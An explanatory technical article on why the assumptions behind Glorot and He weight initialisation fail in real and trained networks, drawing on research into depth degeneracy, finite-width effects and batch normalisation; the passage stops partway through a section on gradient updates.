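# Why the assumptions behind weight initialisation fail in trained networks, and why the rules still work

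## What do the standard initialisation rules assume, and how are they derived?

A neural network computes its output by repeated multiplication and addition, and training adjusts the numbers it multiplies by, called weights. Weight initialisation is the choice of their starting values. Most practitioners draw these values at random from a distribution centred on zero, and two well-known rules set its variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The Glorot rule, or Xavier initialisation, sets the variance to 2/(n_in + n_out), where n_in and n_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs of the weight's layer. The He rule, or Kaiming initialisation, sets it to 2/n_in. Both are forms of variance-preserving initialisation, meant to keep signals from growing or shrinking on average from layer to layer.

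Both rules come from a short calculation about an untrained network. Glorot and Bengio derived the first in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010), where they also noted that simple variance calculations no longer hold during learning, because "the weights values are not anymore independent of the activation values" and the network no longer behaves almost linearly. The gradients they recorded during training did depart from the calculation. In networks with five hidden layers, the rule still cut test error on a synthetic shape-recognition task from 27.15% with the usual heuristic of the time to 15.60%, though on the MNIST handwritten digits the error fell only from 1.76% to 1.64%. The puzzle is why a calculation that stops holding once learning starts should improve the outcome of training that runs for millions of steps.

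### Signals, weights and gradients

A feedforward network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs has n_out neurons, and each neuron has one weight for every input. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias b. The sum is its pre-activation:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

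A fixed nonlinear function f then turns s into the neuron's activation, f(s), and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without f, a network of any depth could compute only a linear function of its input. Glorot and Bengio's calculation suits functions like the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1 that is close to the line f(s) = s near zero. The He rule is for the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

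Training also needs a measure of error, called the loss. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of its gradient from each weight, then repeats the step with more examples. Backpropagation computes the gradients layer by layer, starting at the output. It multiplies the rate of change of the loss with respect to a layer's pre-activations by that layer's weights, which gives the rate of change with respect to the layer's inputs. Multiplying this by the slope of f gives the rate for the pre-activations one layer down, and the process repeats until it reaches the bottom layer. These rates are called back-propagated gradients. The gradient of a single weight is its input activation times the back-propagated gradient at its neuron, so the weight changes at a reasonable rate only if both numbers are a reasonable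 size.

The starting weights have to differ from one another. D2L's *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, a textbook chapter, describes a hidden layer of two neurons whose weights all start at the same constant. Both neurons compute the same activation and receive the same gradient, so they remain identical after every step, and the layer behaves as if it had a single neuron. Drawing the weights at random removes this symmetry, and almost any spread is enough to do so. The spread matters in deep networks because every layer multiplies the signal again. In the same chapter, multiplying a hundred 4-by-4 matrices of random numbers with variance 1 produces entries of 10²³ and more.

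### The forward condition

Take one neuron with its bias at zero, and treat both the weights and the inputs as random: the weights because somebody draws them, the inputs because the examples vary. Fleuret, in *Parameter initialization*, a set of lecture slides, begins with the variance of a product. For two independent random quantities A and B, and with E standing for the average,

Var(AB) = Var(A)Var(B) + Var(A)E(B)² + Var(B)E(A)²

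If both quantities average zero, only the first term remains, so each product of a weight and an input has variance Var(w)Var(x). The n_in products are uncorrelated with each other, which means that their variances add:

Var(s) = n_in Var(w) Var(x)

Glorot and Bengio then suppose that the network starts in a linear regime, with pre-activations so close to zero that f(s) is nearly s. Activation and pre-activation then have the same variance, and each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by n_in Var(w). A factor slightly off 1 is harmless in a shallow network and ruinous in a deep one: fifty layers with a factor of 1.1 enlarge the variance 117 times, and fifty layers with a factor of 0.9 reduce it to about half a per cent. Hence the forward condition:

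n_in Var(w) = 1

This part of the reasoning is older than the Glorot rule. *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks* (Luther and Seung, 2019) traces the choice of variance 1/n to work by LeCun and colleagues in 1998.

Fleuret checks the formula by sending 1,000 random inputs through four linear layers with 5, 50, 100 and 25 inputs. For weights of variance 1, the formula predicts output variances of 5, 250, 25,000 and 625,000, and the measured values are 5.0, 268, 22,856 and 588,038. Dividing each layer's weights by √n_in brings all four variances to between 1.04 and 1.24.

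The variance in these formulas is the total variance of a pre-activation, taken over both the random draw of the weights and the choice of input. It can differ from the variance over inputs in a single network.

### The backward condition and the Glorot compromise

On the way down, the sum runs over a different set of terms. Each input feeds all n_out neurons of its layer, so the gradient with respect to that input is a sum of n_out products, each of a weight and a back-propagated gradient. The same arithmetic shows that the layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by n_out Var(w), and the backward condition is

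n_out Var(w) = 1

A layer with as many outputs as inputs can satisfy both conditions. Any other layer cannot, and for that case Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise that puts the average of the two widths in place of either one:

Var(w) = 2/(n_in + n_out)

In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 outputs, this variance is 1/750. The layer then multiplies the variance of the forward signal by 1.33 and the variance of the gradient by 0.67. These two factors always add up to 2, but they are far apart in layers that narrow sharply. For a final layer with 1,000 inputs and 10 outputs, they are 1.98 and 0.02.

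The heuristic that Glorot and Bengio wanted to replace draws each weight uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the size of the layer below. A uniform distribution between −a and a has variance a²/3, so Var(w) = 1/(3n) and n Var(w) = 1/3, instead of the 1 needed to keep the variance constant. In a stack of equally wide linear layers, the gradient's variance therefore falls to a third of its value at each layer on the backward pass. After five layers the variance is 1/243 of its original value, and the gradient's typical size, which is the square root of the variance, has fallen about sixteenfold. Glorot and Bengio's replacement keeps the uniform distribution but widens its limits to ±√6/√(n_in + n_out), which makes the range √3 times as wide when the layers have equal width.

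They also measured tanh networks just after initialisation. For each layer they computed the average singular value of its Jacobian, roughly the factor by which the layer stretches or shrinks small changes in its input. The average was about 0.5 under the old heuristic and about 0.8 under the new rule. In the linear calculation, the root-mean-square of the singular values is √(1/3), or 0.58, for the heuristic and 1 for the rule. The measured values are somewhat lower, as expected, because an ordinary average cannot exceed a root-mean-square and the slope of tanh is below 1 everywhere except at zero.

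Glorot and Bengio were at first surprised that, under the old heuristic, the weight gradients have roughly the same variance in every layer even though the back-propagated gradients shrink on their way down. In their formulas, a weight's gradient is the product of an activation and a back-propagated gradient. One layer further down, the variance of the back-propagated gradient is smaller by another factor of three, but the variance of the activation is larger by the same factor because it has passed through one layer fewer, so the two changes cancel. Fleuret concludes that the weight gradients have no exponential behaviour to correct, which is right as a comparison between layers. But their shared variance still depends exponentially on depth, because it contains the product of all the layers' factors. In the five-layer example, that product is 1/243 for every layer.

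PyTorch, a widely used software library, still applies the old heuristic by default to the weights of a linear layer. A reply in a PyTorch forum thread, *nn.Linear default weight initialisation assumes leaky relu activation*, explains that this default follows LeCun and colleagues' 1998 paper and that its resemblance to a variant of the He rule is coincidental.

### The factor of 2 for ReLU

A linear regime is out of the question for ReLU, because the function has its kink at zero, exactly where the pre-activations are centred. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, therefore reworked the calculation. ReLU activations are never negative, so their average is above zero and one more term of the product formula survives. With E(w) = 0 but E(x) no longer zero,

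Var(s) = n_in Var(w) E[x²]

The quantity to follow is thus the mean square of the activations, which differs from their variance. Suppose that the weights of the layer below have a distribution symmetric about zero and that its biases are zero. Its pre-activations are then also symmetric about zero, and ReLU removes the negative half, which accounts for half of the mean square. Therefore E[x²] is half the variance of the previous layer's pre-activations, and a layer multiplies the variance from one set of pre-activations to the next by ½ n_in Var(w). Setting this factor to 1 gives the He rule:

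Var(w) = 2/n_in

If a pre-activation is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its ReLU output has a mean of 0.40, a mean square of 0.50 and a variance of 0.34. The right correction is 2, the reciprocal of the mean square. Using the variance instead would give 2.9.

Without the correction, the signal's mean square halves at each layer. If the weights have variance 1/n, as the forward condition for linear layers prescribes, and the inputs have mean square 1, then the first layer's pre-activations also have mean square 1, and ReLU reduces this to 1/2. The second layer's pre-activations therefore have mean square 1/2, and ReLU reduces this to 1/4. After ten layers the mean square is 1/1,024, and after thirty it is below one billionth. This fits with He and colleagues' finding that a 30-layer ReLU network learned under their rule but stalled under the linear one.

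For the gradients, the factor of 2 comes from the slope of ReLU, which is 1 for positive pre-activations and 0 for negative ones, each with probability one half. If the slope is independent of the gradient arriving from the layer above, multiplying by it halves the gradient's mean square, and the backward condition becomes Var(w) = 2/n_out.

He and colleagues saw no need to compromise between the two conditions, since either alone is enough. If every layer's weights have variance 2/n_out, the gradients keep their scale exactly, and the variance of the forward signal changes by a factor of n_in/n_out at each layer. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so the intermediate widths cancel in the product over all layers, leaving only the first and last. If the widths run from 64 to 512, the forward variance changes by a factor of 1/8 in total, whether the network has five layers or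 fifty. All of their models converged with either version.

The Glorot compromise lacks this cancellation. In a network whose layers alternate between 1,000 and 100 neurons, each pair of linear layers multiplies the variance by 1.82 × 0.18, or about 0.33, in both the forward and backward passes, so the variance shrinks exponentially with depth. The difference hardly matters where widths change slowly, as in most designs. Glorot and Bengio report the same gains for networks whose layers steadily widen or narrow as for those of constant width.

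The rule extends to a ReLU variant that multiplies negative inputs by a slope a instead of setting them to zero. The condition is then ½(1 + a²) n_in Var(w) = 1, which gives the He rule at a = 0 and the linear forward condition at a = 1. PyTorch's initialisation page, *torch.nn.init* (2019), gives the same correction as a multiplier on the standard deviation, which is √2 for ReLU. Users can choose between n_in and n_out, and n_in is the default. In convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across an image, n_in is the filter's area times the number of input channels. A 3-by-3 filter over 64 channels has 576 inputs, so the He rule gives its weights a standard deviation of 0.059.

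### The assumptions, listed

Glorot and Bengio state three hypotheses, but their algebra needs several more: the three are a linear regime at initialisation, independently drawn weights, and input features of equal variance. *Principled Weight Initialization for Hypernetworks* (Chang, Flokas and Lipson, 2023) gives a fuller list for a linear layer, and He and colleagues name the assumptions that ReLU requires. The table combines these assumptions.

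| Subject | Assumption | Where the derivations use it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Independent of one another, with mean zero and one common variance in each layer | Both rules, in both directions |
| Weights | Independent of the inputs they multiply | Both rules, forward |
| Weights | Independent of the gradients they multiply | Both rules, backward |
| Weights | Distribution symmetric about zero | He rule |
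| Biases | Zero | Both rules, forward |
| Data and signals | Inputs to a layer independent of one another | Both rules, forward |
| Data and signals | Inputs to a layer have mean zero | Glorot rule, forward |
| Data and signals | Inputs to a layer have one common variance or mean square | Both rules, forward |
| Activation function | Nearly linear around zero, with slope 1 | Glorot rule |
| Activation function | On-off pattern of ReLU independent of the gradient from above | He rule, backward |

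The assumptions in the table do not hold exactly in a working network. Chang and colleagues call those behind the Glorot rule strictly invalid in any non-linear network, though they add that functions such as tanh come close to satisfying them at the start of training. Layer inputs also violate the assumptions, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent and ReLU activations do not have zero mean. If the rules needed every assumption to hold, they should fail as soon as training begins.

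### What the rules need from the data

They do not fail, because the assumptions about the data are a convenience of the textbook proof. Hold the input x fixed, whatever numbers it contains, and let only the weights vary. Draw them independently with mean zero and variance σ², and write w·x for the weighted sum. Its square is a sum over all pairs of inputs, so its average over the draws is

E[(w·x)²] = Σⱼ Σₖ E[wⱼwₖ] xⱼxₖ

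For two different weights, independence and zero mean make E[wⱼwₖ] equal to zero. For a weight paired with itself it equals σ². Only the squares survive:

E[(w·x)²] = σ²(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) = σ²‖x‖²

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector. The mean square of the weighted sum depends only on this length and σ², not on how the inputs relate to one another. For example, (1, 1, 1, 1), which has identical entries and a mean well away from zero, has squared length 4, and so does (2, 0, 0, 0), so both give a mean square of 4σ². With σ² = 1/n, the mean square of the weighted sum equals the mean square of the inputs. This is the forward condition again, now without any assumption about the data.

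The factor of 2 also holds for "any fixed input, which need not be random", as Hanin and Rolnick (2018) prove in *How to Start Training*. Their argument relies on the weights and biases having distributions that are symmetric about zero. Reversing the sign of every weight and bias that enters a neuron therefore gives an equally probable draw and reverses the sign of the pre-activation. Positive and negative pre-activations thus contribute equally to the mean square, and ReLU keeps half of it on average. The biases need not be zero, and each layer adds half of its bias variance to the mean square.

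The same argument applies to each later layer in turn. From the second layer on, the inputs are activations of the layer below, which correlate with one another and, after ReLU, are never negative. But each layer's weights are drawn independently of those activations, so we can hold the activations fixed and apply the identity again. Hanin and Rolnick find that with zero biases and weights of variance κ·2/n_in, the average mean square after d layers is exactly κ^d times that of the input. The He rule corresponds to κ = 1, weights of variance 1/n_in to κ = 1/2, and PyTorch's default for linear layers to κ = 1/6. Luther and Seung also note that under the He rule the total variance is the same for every pre-activation, "regardless of the sample distribution". This variance is 2 for inputs of mean square 1, because He and colleagues keep the factor of 2 in the first layer too. No ReLU precedes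 that layer to offset the factor, so the variance doubles there, but it does not grow further in later layers.

The identity holds for an average over random draws of the weights, but a practitioner draws them only once. Within a single wide layer, one draw usually gives a mean square close to that average. Each neuron has its own independent set of weights, so the mean square across a layer of 1,000 neurons is itself an average over 1,000 draws. In Hanin and Rolnick's analysis, the variance of the fluctuation that one layer adds to the mean square is inversely proportional to the layer's width.

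The identity does require the weights to be independent of the inputs. If the input is again (1, 1, 1, 1) and all four weights equal σ, the weights are no larger than typical random weights, but they point in the same direction as the input. The weighted sum is then 4σ and its square is 16σ², four times what the identity gives. With n inputs the square is n times too large, so in a layer of 1,000 inputs, fully aligned weights produce a mean square 1,000 times that of random weights of the same size. Alignment, the degree to which a layer's weights point in the same directions as its inputs, is low for random weights, and the rules depend on that.

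The backward half of the derivation is less well justified, even before training. A similar identity holds when a fixed list of gradients is multiplied by freshly drawn weights, but backpropagation reuses the weights from the forward pass. Those weights helped to determine the pre-activations, the slopes of f and the loss from which the gradients come. The derivation relies on the gradient independence assumption, which treats the weights used in the backward pass as a separate draw. *Tensor Programs II* (2020) describes this assumption as a heuristic that ignores a real dependence but gives results that agree with simulation when the layers are wide. *Tensor Programs III* (2020) proves that it gives the right answer for the neural tangent kernel, a quantity built from the inner products of gradients for pairs of inputs, if the output layer's weights are independent of the activations they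 multiply.

*Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the backward pass at initialisation starts from the output weights, a freshly drawn random vector that is independent of the activations below. Reusing each layer's weights in the backward pass introduces some dependence further down, but it stays weak as long as the layers are wide. For fully connected ReLU networks, *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?* (Hanin, 2018) rigorously derives exact formulas for the even moments, including the mean square, of the derivatives of a random network's outputs with respect to its inputs.

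## Which assumptions already fail before training begins?

Some of the assumptions are false before the first training step. For example, Skorski, Theobald and Temperoni point out in *Revisiting Weight Initialization of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that back-propagated gradients already depend on the forward weights in the first pass. The average in the forward calculation is still correct.

But a correct average can still describe any one network poorly. The He rule fixes the total variance of a pre-activation, which combines variation across inputs with variation across random draws of the weights. It doesn't guarantee that, within a single network, different inputs keep producing different signals or that signals stay the same size through any number of layers. Readers usually assume both, but neither holds in deep ReLU networks.

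### Variance over inputs and variance over networks

Fix one network and feed it many inputs. Each pre-activation then has a mean and a variance over those inputs, called its sample mean and sample variance. In each network, the mean square of the pre-activation is the sample variance plus the square of the sample mean. Luther and Seung average this identity over random draws of the weights. With σ² for the total variance, v² for the average sample variance and m² for the average squared sample mean, it becomes

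σ² = m² + v²

The He rule keeps σ² constant from layer to layer but does not determine how it is split between the two terms. In an extreme case, a neuron's pre-activation could be 1.41 for every input in half of all networks and −1.41 for every input in the other half. Its total variance would be 2, as the rule prescribes for inputs of mean square 1, but its sample variance would be zero, so in any given network it would carry no information about the input.

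Deep ReLU networks drift towards this extreme. In the first layer, if the inputs have mean zero, m² is zero and all the variance is over inputs. Multiplying by random weights preserves this split, because on average it scales the mean signal and the deviations from it by the same factor, but ReLU changes it. Replacing negative numbers with zero raises the mean of any signal that is sometimes negative and lowers its variance. For a normal pre-activation with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean square after ReLU is 0.50, made up of 0.16 squared mean and 0.34 variance. The He weights of the next layer double both parts. This brings the total back to 1, as the rule requires, but 32% of it is now squared mean.

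### How inputs become alike

The share m²/σ² is also the average cosine similarity between the signals that two different inputs produce, provided that the inputs have the same length. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two that are perpendicular. In a very wide layer, the similarity c of two incoming signals determines the similarity K(c) after the next ReLU:

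K(c) = 2 E[ReLU(z₁) ReLU(z₂)]

Here z₁ and z₂ are the pre-activations of one neuron for the two inputs, both normal with variance 1 and with correlation c, and the 2 makes up for the half of the mean square that ReLU removes. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, give the closed form in terms of the angle θ between the signals, where c = cos θ:

K(c) = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π

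Two unrelated inputs with many independent components are almost perpendicular, so c starts at 0 and θ at π/2. The formula gives K(0) = 1/π, or 0.318, which is the 32% found above. A similarity of 0.318 corresponds to an angle of 1.247 radians, and putting this into the formula gives (0.948 + 0.603)/π, or 0.494. Repeating this step gives the rest of the table.

| ReLU layers passed | Cosine similarity of two unrelated inputs | Share of the next layer's total variance that is over inputs |
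|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 51% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 13% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1% |

Since K(c) is greater than c for every c below 1, the similarity rises with each layer and tends to 1. It rises slowly near 1, because the slope of K approaches 1 there. When the angle is small, a layer reduces it from θ to roughly θ(1 − θ/3π), so each reduction is proportionally smaller than the last, and after ℓ layers the angle is of the order of 3π/ℓ. This effect is much milder than that of a wrong weight variance, which grows exponentially with depth. The slope near 1 also explains how a network can preserve gradients while making its inputs harder to tell apart. Gradients measure the response to tiny changes, and two inputs a tiny distance apart stay about as far apart as they were, while larger differences shrink.

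After fifty layers, a pre-activation's standard deviation over inputs is about a ninth of its total standard deviation, so all inputs produce nearly the same vector. Luther and Seung describe most neurons at this depth as fluctuating slightly around a large positive or large negative mean. For almost all inputs, neurons with a positive mean pass their signal on unchanged, as a linear neuron would, and those with a negative mean output zero. The "probability one half" behind the factor of 2 still holds across neurons or across draws of the weights, but it is badly wrong over inputs for a single deep neuron in one network.

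The same thing happens at the output. *Initial Guessing Bias* (2023), a paper on untrained classifiers, finds that the spread of sample means across a network's neurons narrows as the dataset grows if the network is linear, but stays the same if it uses ReLU. An output neuron with a high mean has the largest output for most inputs, so an untrained network can favour some classes over others.

The map K assumes infinitely wide layers and inputs with independent components. Luther and Seung relaxed the first assumption by simulating 30 random networks of 50 layers at each of five widths, from 30 to 3,000. They measured the ratio of sample mean to sample standard deviation, which was below the predicted curve but got closer to it as the layers widened. They also tried two convolutional networks on real images. In ALL-CNN-C, an object-recognition network with nine convolutional layers, the ratio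 rose at every layer. In U-Net, which marks out structures in microscope images, it rose until about the twelfth layer and then fell. Luther and Seung attributed the fall mainly to skip connections, which carry signals from early layers directly to late ones.

### Keeping the inputs apart makes gradients grow

If losing sample variance matters, a network that preserves it at the start should train better. Luther and Seung compared two ways of setting the starting weights, both of which pass five small batches of data through the network and adjust one layer at a time. One rescales each layer's weights to keep the total variance constant. The other first gives each neuron a bias that cancels its sample mean, then rescales. The version with centred pre-activations trained faster on both ALL-CNN-C and U-Net with each of two optimisers, even though every setting used the best of four learning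 rates. The mean-to-deviation ratios of the two versions became similar within a few thousand steps, but the centred version still had a lower loss well after 10,000 steps.

This is fair evidence that preserving total variance is not the best available way to initialise a network, though it comes from only three random seeds per setting. The reason for the gain is less clear, because centring also changes the gradients.

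Batch normalisation subtracts from each pre-activation its mean over the current batch of examples and divides the result by its standard deviation over the batch. This sets the sample mean to zero and the sample variance to a constant in every layer, which stops that variance from shrinking with depth. After one ReLU layer, however, the sample variance is only 1 − 1/π, or 0.68, of the mean square, so the standard deviation is 0.826 of the root mean square. Batch normalisation therefore multiplies the signal by 1/0.826, or 1.21, to restore the standard deviation. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by the same 1.21. He weights alone would have kept the gradient's size constant, but with this extra factor it grows about 14,000-fold over fifty layers.

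Luther and Seung call this argument informal because it leaves out the gradient that flows through the batch statistics, but their simulations support it. In networks of 50 layers and 3,000 neurons per layer, the logarithm of the mean square gradient changed by 0.381 per layer, against a prediction of 0.383. The centring biases had nearly the same effect as batch normalisation, at 0.379. Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, include the gradient through the batch statistics when they derive the rate. For large batches, the squared gradient of a ReLU network grows by a factor of π/(π − 1), or 1.467, per layer, so the gradient's magnitude again grows by a factor of 1.21. No choice of weight variance can prevent this growth, because the normalisation cancels any rescaling of the weights. Activation functions closer to linear reduce the growth.

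These figures apply only to plain networks without skip connections at the start of training, and don't cover what normalisation does during training. They show a trade-off, because weights that keep the gradient's size constant let the representations of different inputs become alike, while a network that keeps them apart has growing gradients. Luther and Seung link this difference to how the layers work, since the first network is nearly linear in its upper layers and the second uses the nonlinearity of every ReLU.

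### The average network and the typical one

The argument so far assumes layers so wide that every draw of the weights gives signals of the same length. In a real layer, the signal's mean square varies a little from draw to draw, and these variations multiply with depth. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, illustrates the consequence with a quantity that starts at 1 and is multiplied at each layer by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. The average over many networks stays at 1. But in most networks the two factors occur about equally often, and each pair multiplies the quantity by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. After a hundred layers, the quantity has fallen to about 0.6 in a typical network, while a few networks with an unusual number of 1.1s keep the average at 1.

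The size of the effect in a ReLU network follows from a short calculation. Let the inputs to a layer have mean square M. Under the He rule with normally distributed weights, each pre-activation is normal with variance 2M, so its fourth power averages 3(2M)² = 12M². ReLU keeps half of this, 6M². The squared activation has mean M, and its variance is therefore 6M² − M² = 5M². Averaging over the n neurons of the layer divides the variance by n. Each layer thus multiplies the mean square by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. The logarithm of such a factor is, on average, minus half the variance, or −5/(2n), and over L layers the mean square of a typical network shrinks to about

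exp(−5L/2n)

In a randomly initialised ReLU network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, the median ratio of the signal's squared length after the last layer to its squared length at the input is about e^(−2.5), or 0.08. The He rule still keeps the average ratio over all such networks at exactly 1.

Only the ratio of depth to width enters the formula. If the widths differ, the sum of their reciprocals replaces L/n, and Hanin and Rolnick prove that the variance of the mean square grows exponentially with this sum. They tested whether this matters in practice by counting how many passes through MNIST a network needed to reach 20% accuracy. Networks whose layers alternated between 30 and 10 neurons started to learn about as fast as networks with 15 neurons in every layer. Both kinds of network have the same sum at the same depth, because 1/30 + 1/10 = 1/15 + 1/15. Networks with 20 neurons in every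 layer have a smaller sum and learned faster at every depth.

There are also exact results for layers of finite width. Burkholz and Dubatovka (2019), in *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry*, derive the full distribution of the signals in networks with normally distributed weights. In their example, with 200 neurons per layer and MNIST images as inputs, the He rule keeps the signal's average squared length constant through nine layers, but the right tail of the distribution keeps getting longer. Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle (2026), in *Optimal Initialization in Depth*, prove a law for leaky ReLU, the variant with a small slope for negative inputs. As the network gets deeper, the logarithm of the signal's length, divided by the number of layers, converges to a fixed value called the Lyapunov exponent. Under the He rule this exponent is negative and approaches zero only as the width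 grows, so the signal vanishes exponentially with depth in almost every network. The table gives their exponents for a slope of 0.1 and the resulting typical signal lengths.

| Neurons per layer | Lyapunov exponent under the He rule | Typical length after 100 layers, relative to the input |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.188 | 0.000000007 |
| 16 | −0.085 | 0.0002 |
| 64 | −0.020 | 0.14 |
| 128 | −0.010 | 0.37 |
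| 1,024 | −0.001 | 0.9 |

The law does not hold for plain ReLU, because every unit in a layer can output zero at once. For a given input, this happens with probability 1/2ⁿ in a layer of n units, which is negligible at ordinary widths.

Gradients behave the same way. Caesar shows that the squared length of a gradient with a random direction at the output has the same distribution over networks as the squared distance between two nearby inputs. In tanh networks of width 64, with variances that would preserve gradients exactly at infinite width, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output is 8% of its value at the output.

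### Kurtosis and the vanishing variance

Grzejdziak-Zdziarski, Tax and Loog (2025), in *The Vanishing Empirical Variance in Randomly Initialized Deep ReLU Networks*, reach a similar conclusion using a different statistic, kurtosis. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a quantity's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and is large when rare, extreme values account for much of the variance. They prove that under the He rule the kurtosis of the outputs grows without limit as layers are added, as long as every layer has at least two neurons and no layer exceeds some maximum width.

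The proof uses the fact that one of the assumptions is false. Kaiming He and colleagues treated the pre-activations within a layer as independent of one another, but their weights guarantee only that the pre-activations are uncorrelated. All neurons in a layer receive the same input vector, and if that vector is long, their pre-activations all tend to be large in magnitude. The squares of the pre-activations are therefore correlated, and the correlation builds up from layer to layer. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and colleagues track this build-up with a recursion for the kurtosis and the covariance of the squares. For ReLU and normally distributed weights, the recursion reduces to multiplying the kurtosis by 1 + 5/n at each layer from the second on, where n is the number of neurons per layer. The 5/n is the same fluctuation in the mean square as before. The kurtosis grows by 50% per layer when layers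 have 10 neurons, and by 2.5% when they have 200.

They conclude that the variance measured on any finite set of inputs tends to zero with depth, even though the theoretical variance stays constant. This step is less secure than the theorem, because it uses a formula for independent samples, although all inputs to a network share its weights, and it approximates the distribution of the measured variance. Growing kurtosis alone would not be enough, since the typical measured variance does not vanish for a quantity that nearly always has ordinary values and very rarely has enormous ones. The conclusion is still right for the networks in question. Kogler and colleagues' law implies it for leaky ReLU, and simulation supports it. Of 10,000 random networks with 10 neurons per layer, at least 90% had a measured variance below 0.001 after 80 layers, under both the Glorot and the He rule.

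The training runs in the same paper show the effect at extreme depth. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and colleagues trained networks of width 10 with up to 100 layers and networks of width 200 with up to 500. After 500 steps, the deepest networks had not trained with any of the five random initialisation methods they tried. A non-random method, which sets most layers to copy their input, still worked.

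### Which departure does more harm

Before training, a deep ReLU network has two defects that the variance rule does not show. The signals from different inputs become more alike with depth, and in narrow networks the typical signal also shrinks. Finite width affects the first defect too. Jakub and Nica find that, for two inputs whose signals are separated by an angle θ in a network of width n, the logarithm of sin²θ falls on average by about 2θ/3π + 2/n per layer, with a variance of about 8/n. The first term is the infinite-width effect and fades as the angle closes, but the second stays constant, so the angle eventually shrinks exponentially. The two terms are equal roughly where the depth equals the width. In 5,000 simulated networks of width 256, the angle followed this prediction and fell faster than the infinite-width formula allows.

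That seems to contradict Luther and Seung's finding that narrow networks lost sample variance more slowly than infinitely wide ones, probably because the two studies measured different things. Jakub and Nica averaged the logarithm of an angle, which reflects the typical pair of inputs. Luther and Seung's ratio averages squared differences over a hundred inputs, so a few distant pairs can dominate it. It also depends on differences in length, which do not affect an angle. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) describes the theory of the limit in which depth and width grow together as largely open, especially for ReLU networks with more than one input.

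Training experiments offer some evidence on which defect matters more. Jakub and Nica trained 45 architectures on three image datasets for one pass through the data, and those with a smaller predicted angle at the start tended to end with lower accuracy. The architectures also differed in depth and width, so the angle may not be the cause. Caesar came closer to separating the two defects, using networks with 96 layers of 64 neurons trained on MNIST for two passes. ReLU networks under the He rule averaged 49% accuracy. Raising the weight variance by about 4%, so that the typical signal keeps its length, gave 48%, a difference within the margin of error. Caesar also combined the corrected variance with a rescaled first layer and leaky ReLUs whose slope limits how far the inputs can merge. These networks reached 91% at a learning rate at which all hundred of them trained.

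The last recipe changes several things at once, including the correction for the typical network, which did not help by itself at this depth. At 32 layers, the correction alone raised accuracy slightly, from 91.0% to 92.0%, while the full recipe reached 94.0%. The merging of inputs therefore appears to be the more serious defect at width 64. In much narrower networks, the shrinking signal can determine whether training starts at all. Kogler and colleagues trained leaky ReLU networks with 100 layers of 10 neurons each on MNIST, and variances chosen to make the Lyapunov exponent zero clearly outperformed the He rule. Some runs failed to learn, and the rest scored above 85% on average.

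## How does gradient descent break independence and zero mean?

The forward calculation assumes that the weights have mean zero and are independent of their inputs. Gradient descent computes each update from those inputs, so the first step makes the weights depend on them, and with ReLU it also moves the mean away from zero. Both changes can greatly affect the signals while the weights hardly change in size.

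### An update points along the input

Take one neuron with inputs x, weights w, pre-activation s = w·x and back-propagated gradient δ. The gradient of the weight on input j is δxⱼ, and a step of gradient descent subtracts this times the learning rate η, so the whole weight vector changes by

Δw = −ηδx

This is the input multiplied by a scalar, which may be negative. Before the step, w was independent of x. The step adds a component along x to w, with the sign that lowers the loss on this example.

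The update also makes the weights depend on one another. Each weight changes in proportion to its neuron's δ times its input xⱼ, so the changes to weights that share a neuron or an input have a common factor. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, one example changes a million weights, but 2,000 numbers determine all the changes.

If the same example returns and the layer's input is still x, the pre-activation has moved by

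Δs = Δw·x = −ηδ(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) = −ηδ‖x‖²

All n terms have the same sign, so they add up. In the original sum w·x the terms have random signs and mostly cancel.

### Why a small update has a large effect

Suppose that a layer has 1,024 inputs with mean square 1 and weights with variance 1/1,024. The input vector has length √1,024 = 32, a neuron's weight vector has length 1, and its pre-activation has a standard deviation of 1. An update of length 1/32 that points along the input changes the pre-activation by (1/32) × 32 = 1, a full standard deviation, although the relative update (the update's size divided by the weights' size) is only 3%. An update of the same length in a random direction would typically change the pre-activation by about 0.03.

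The variance formula does not account for this because it contains only the sizes of the weights and inputs. The table compares the formula's prediction with the actual mean square after several such updates in the same direction, assuming this direction is unrelated to the initial value of s.

| Aligned updates, each 1/32 the size of the initial weights | Mean square predicted from the size of the weights | Actual mean square |
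|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.001 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.009 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 101 |

Ten full-sized steps in one direction are unlikely in practice, because δ shrinks or changes sign as the loss on the example falls, but the formula already fails in the first row after zero.

In a layer with n inputs, a relative weight update of 1/√n moves a pre-activation by one standard deviation. This is 10% for 100 inputs and 1% for 10,000, so the same relative update changes pre-activations more in a wider layer. The learning rate determines whether training takes steps of this size. In the lazy regime, the steps are too small to change the pre-activations much, while the maximal update parameterisation (μP) adjusts learning rates so that the change is similar at every width.

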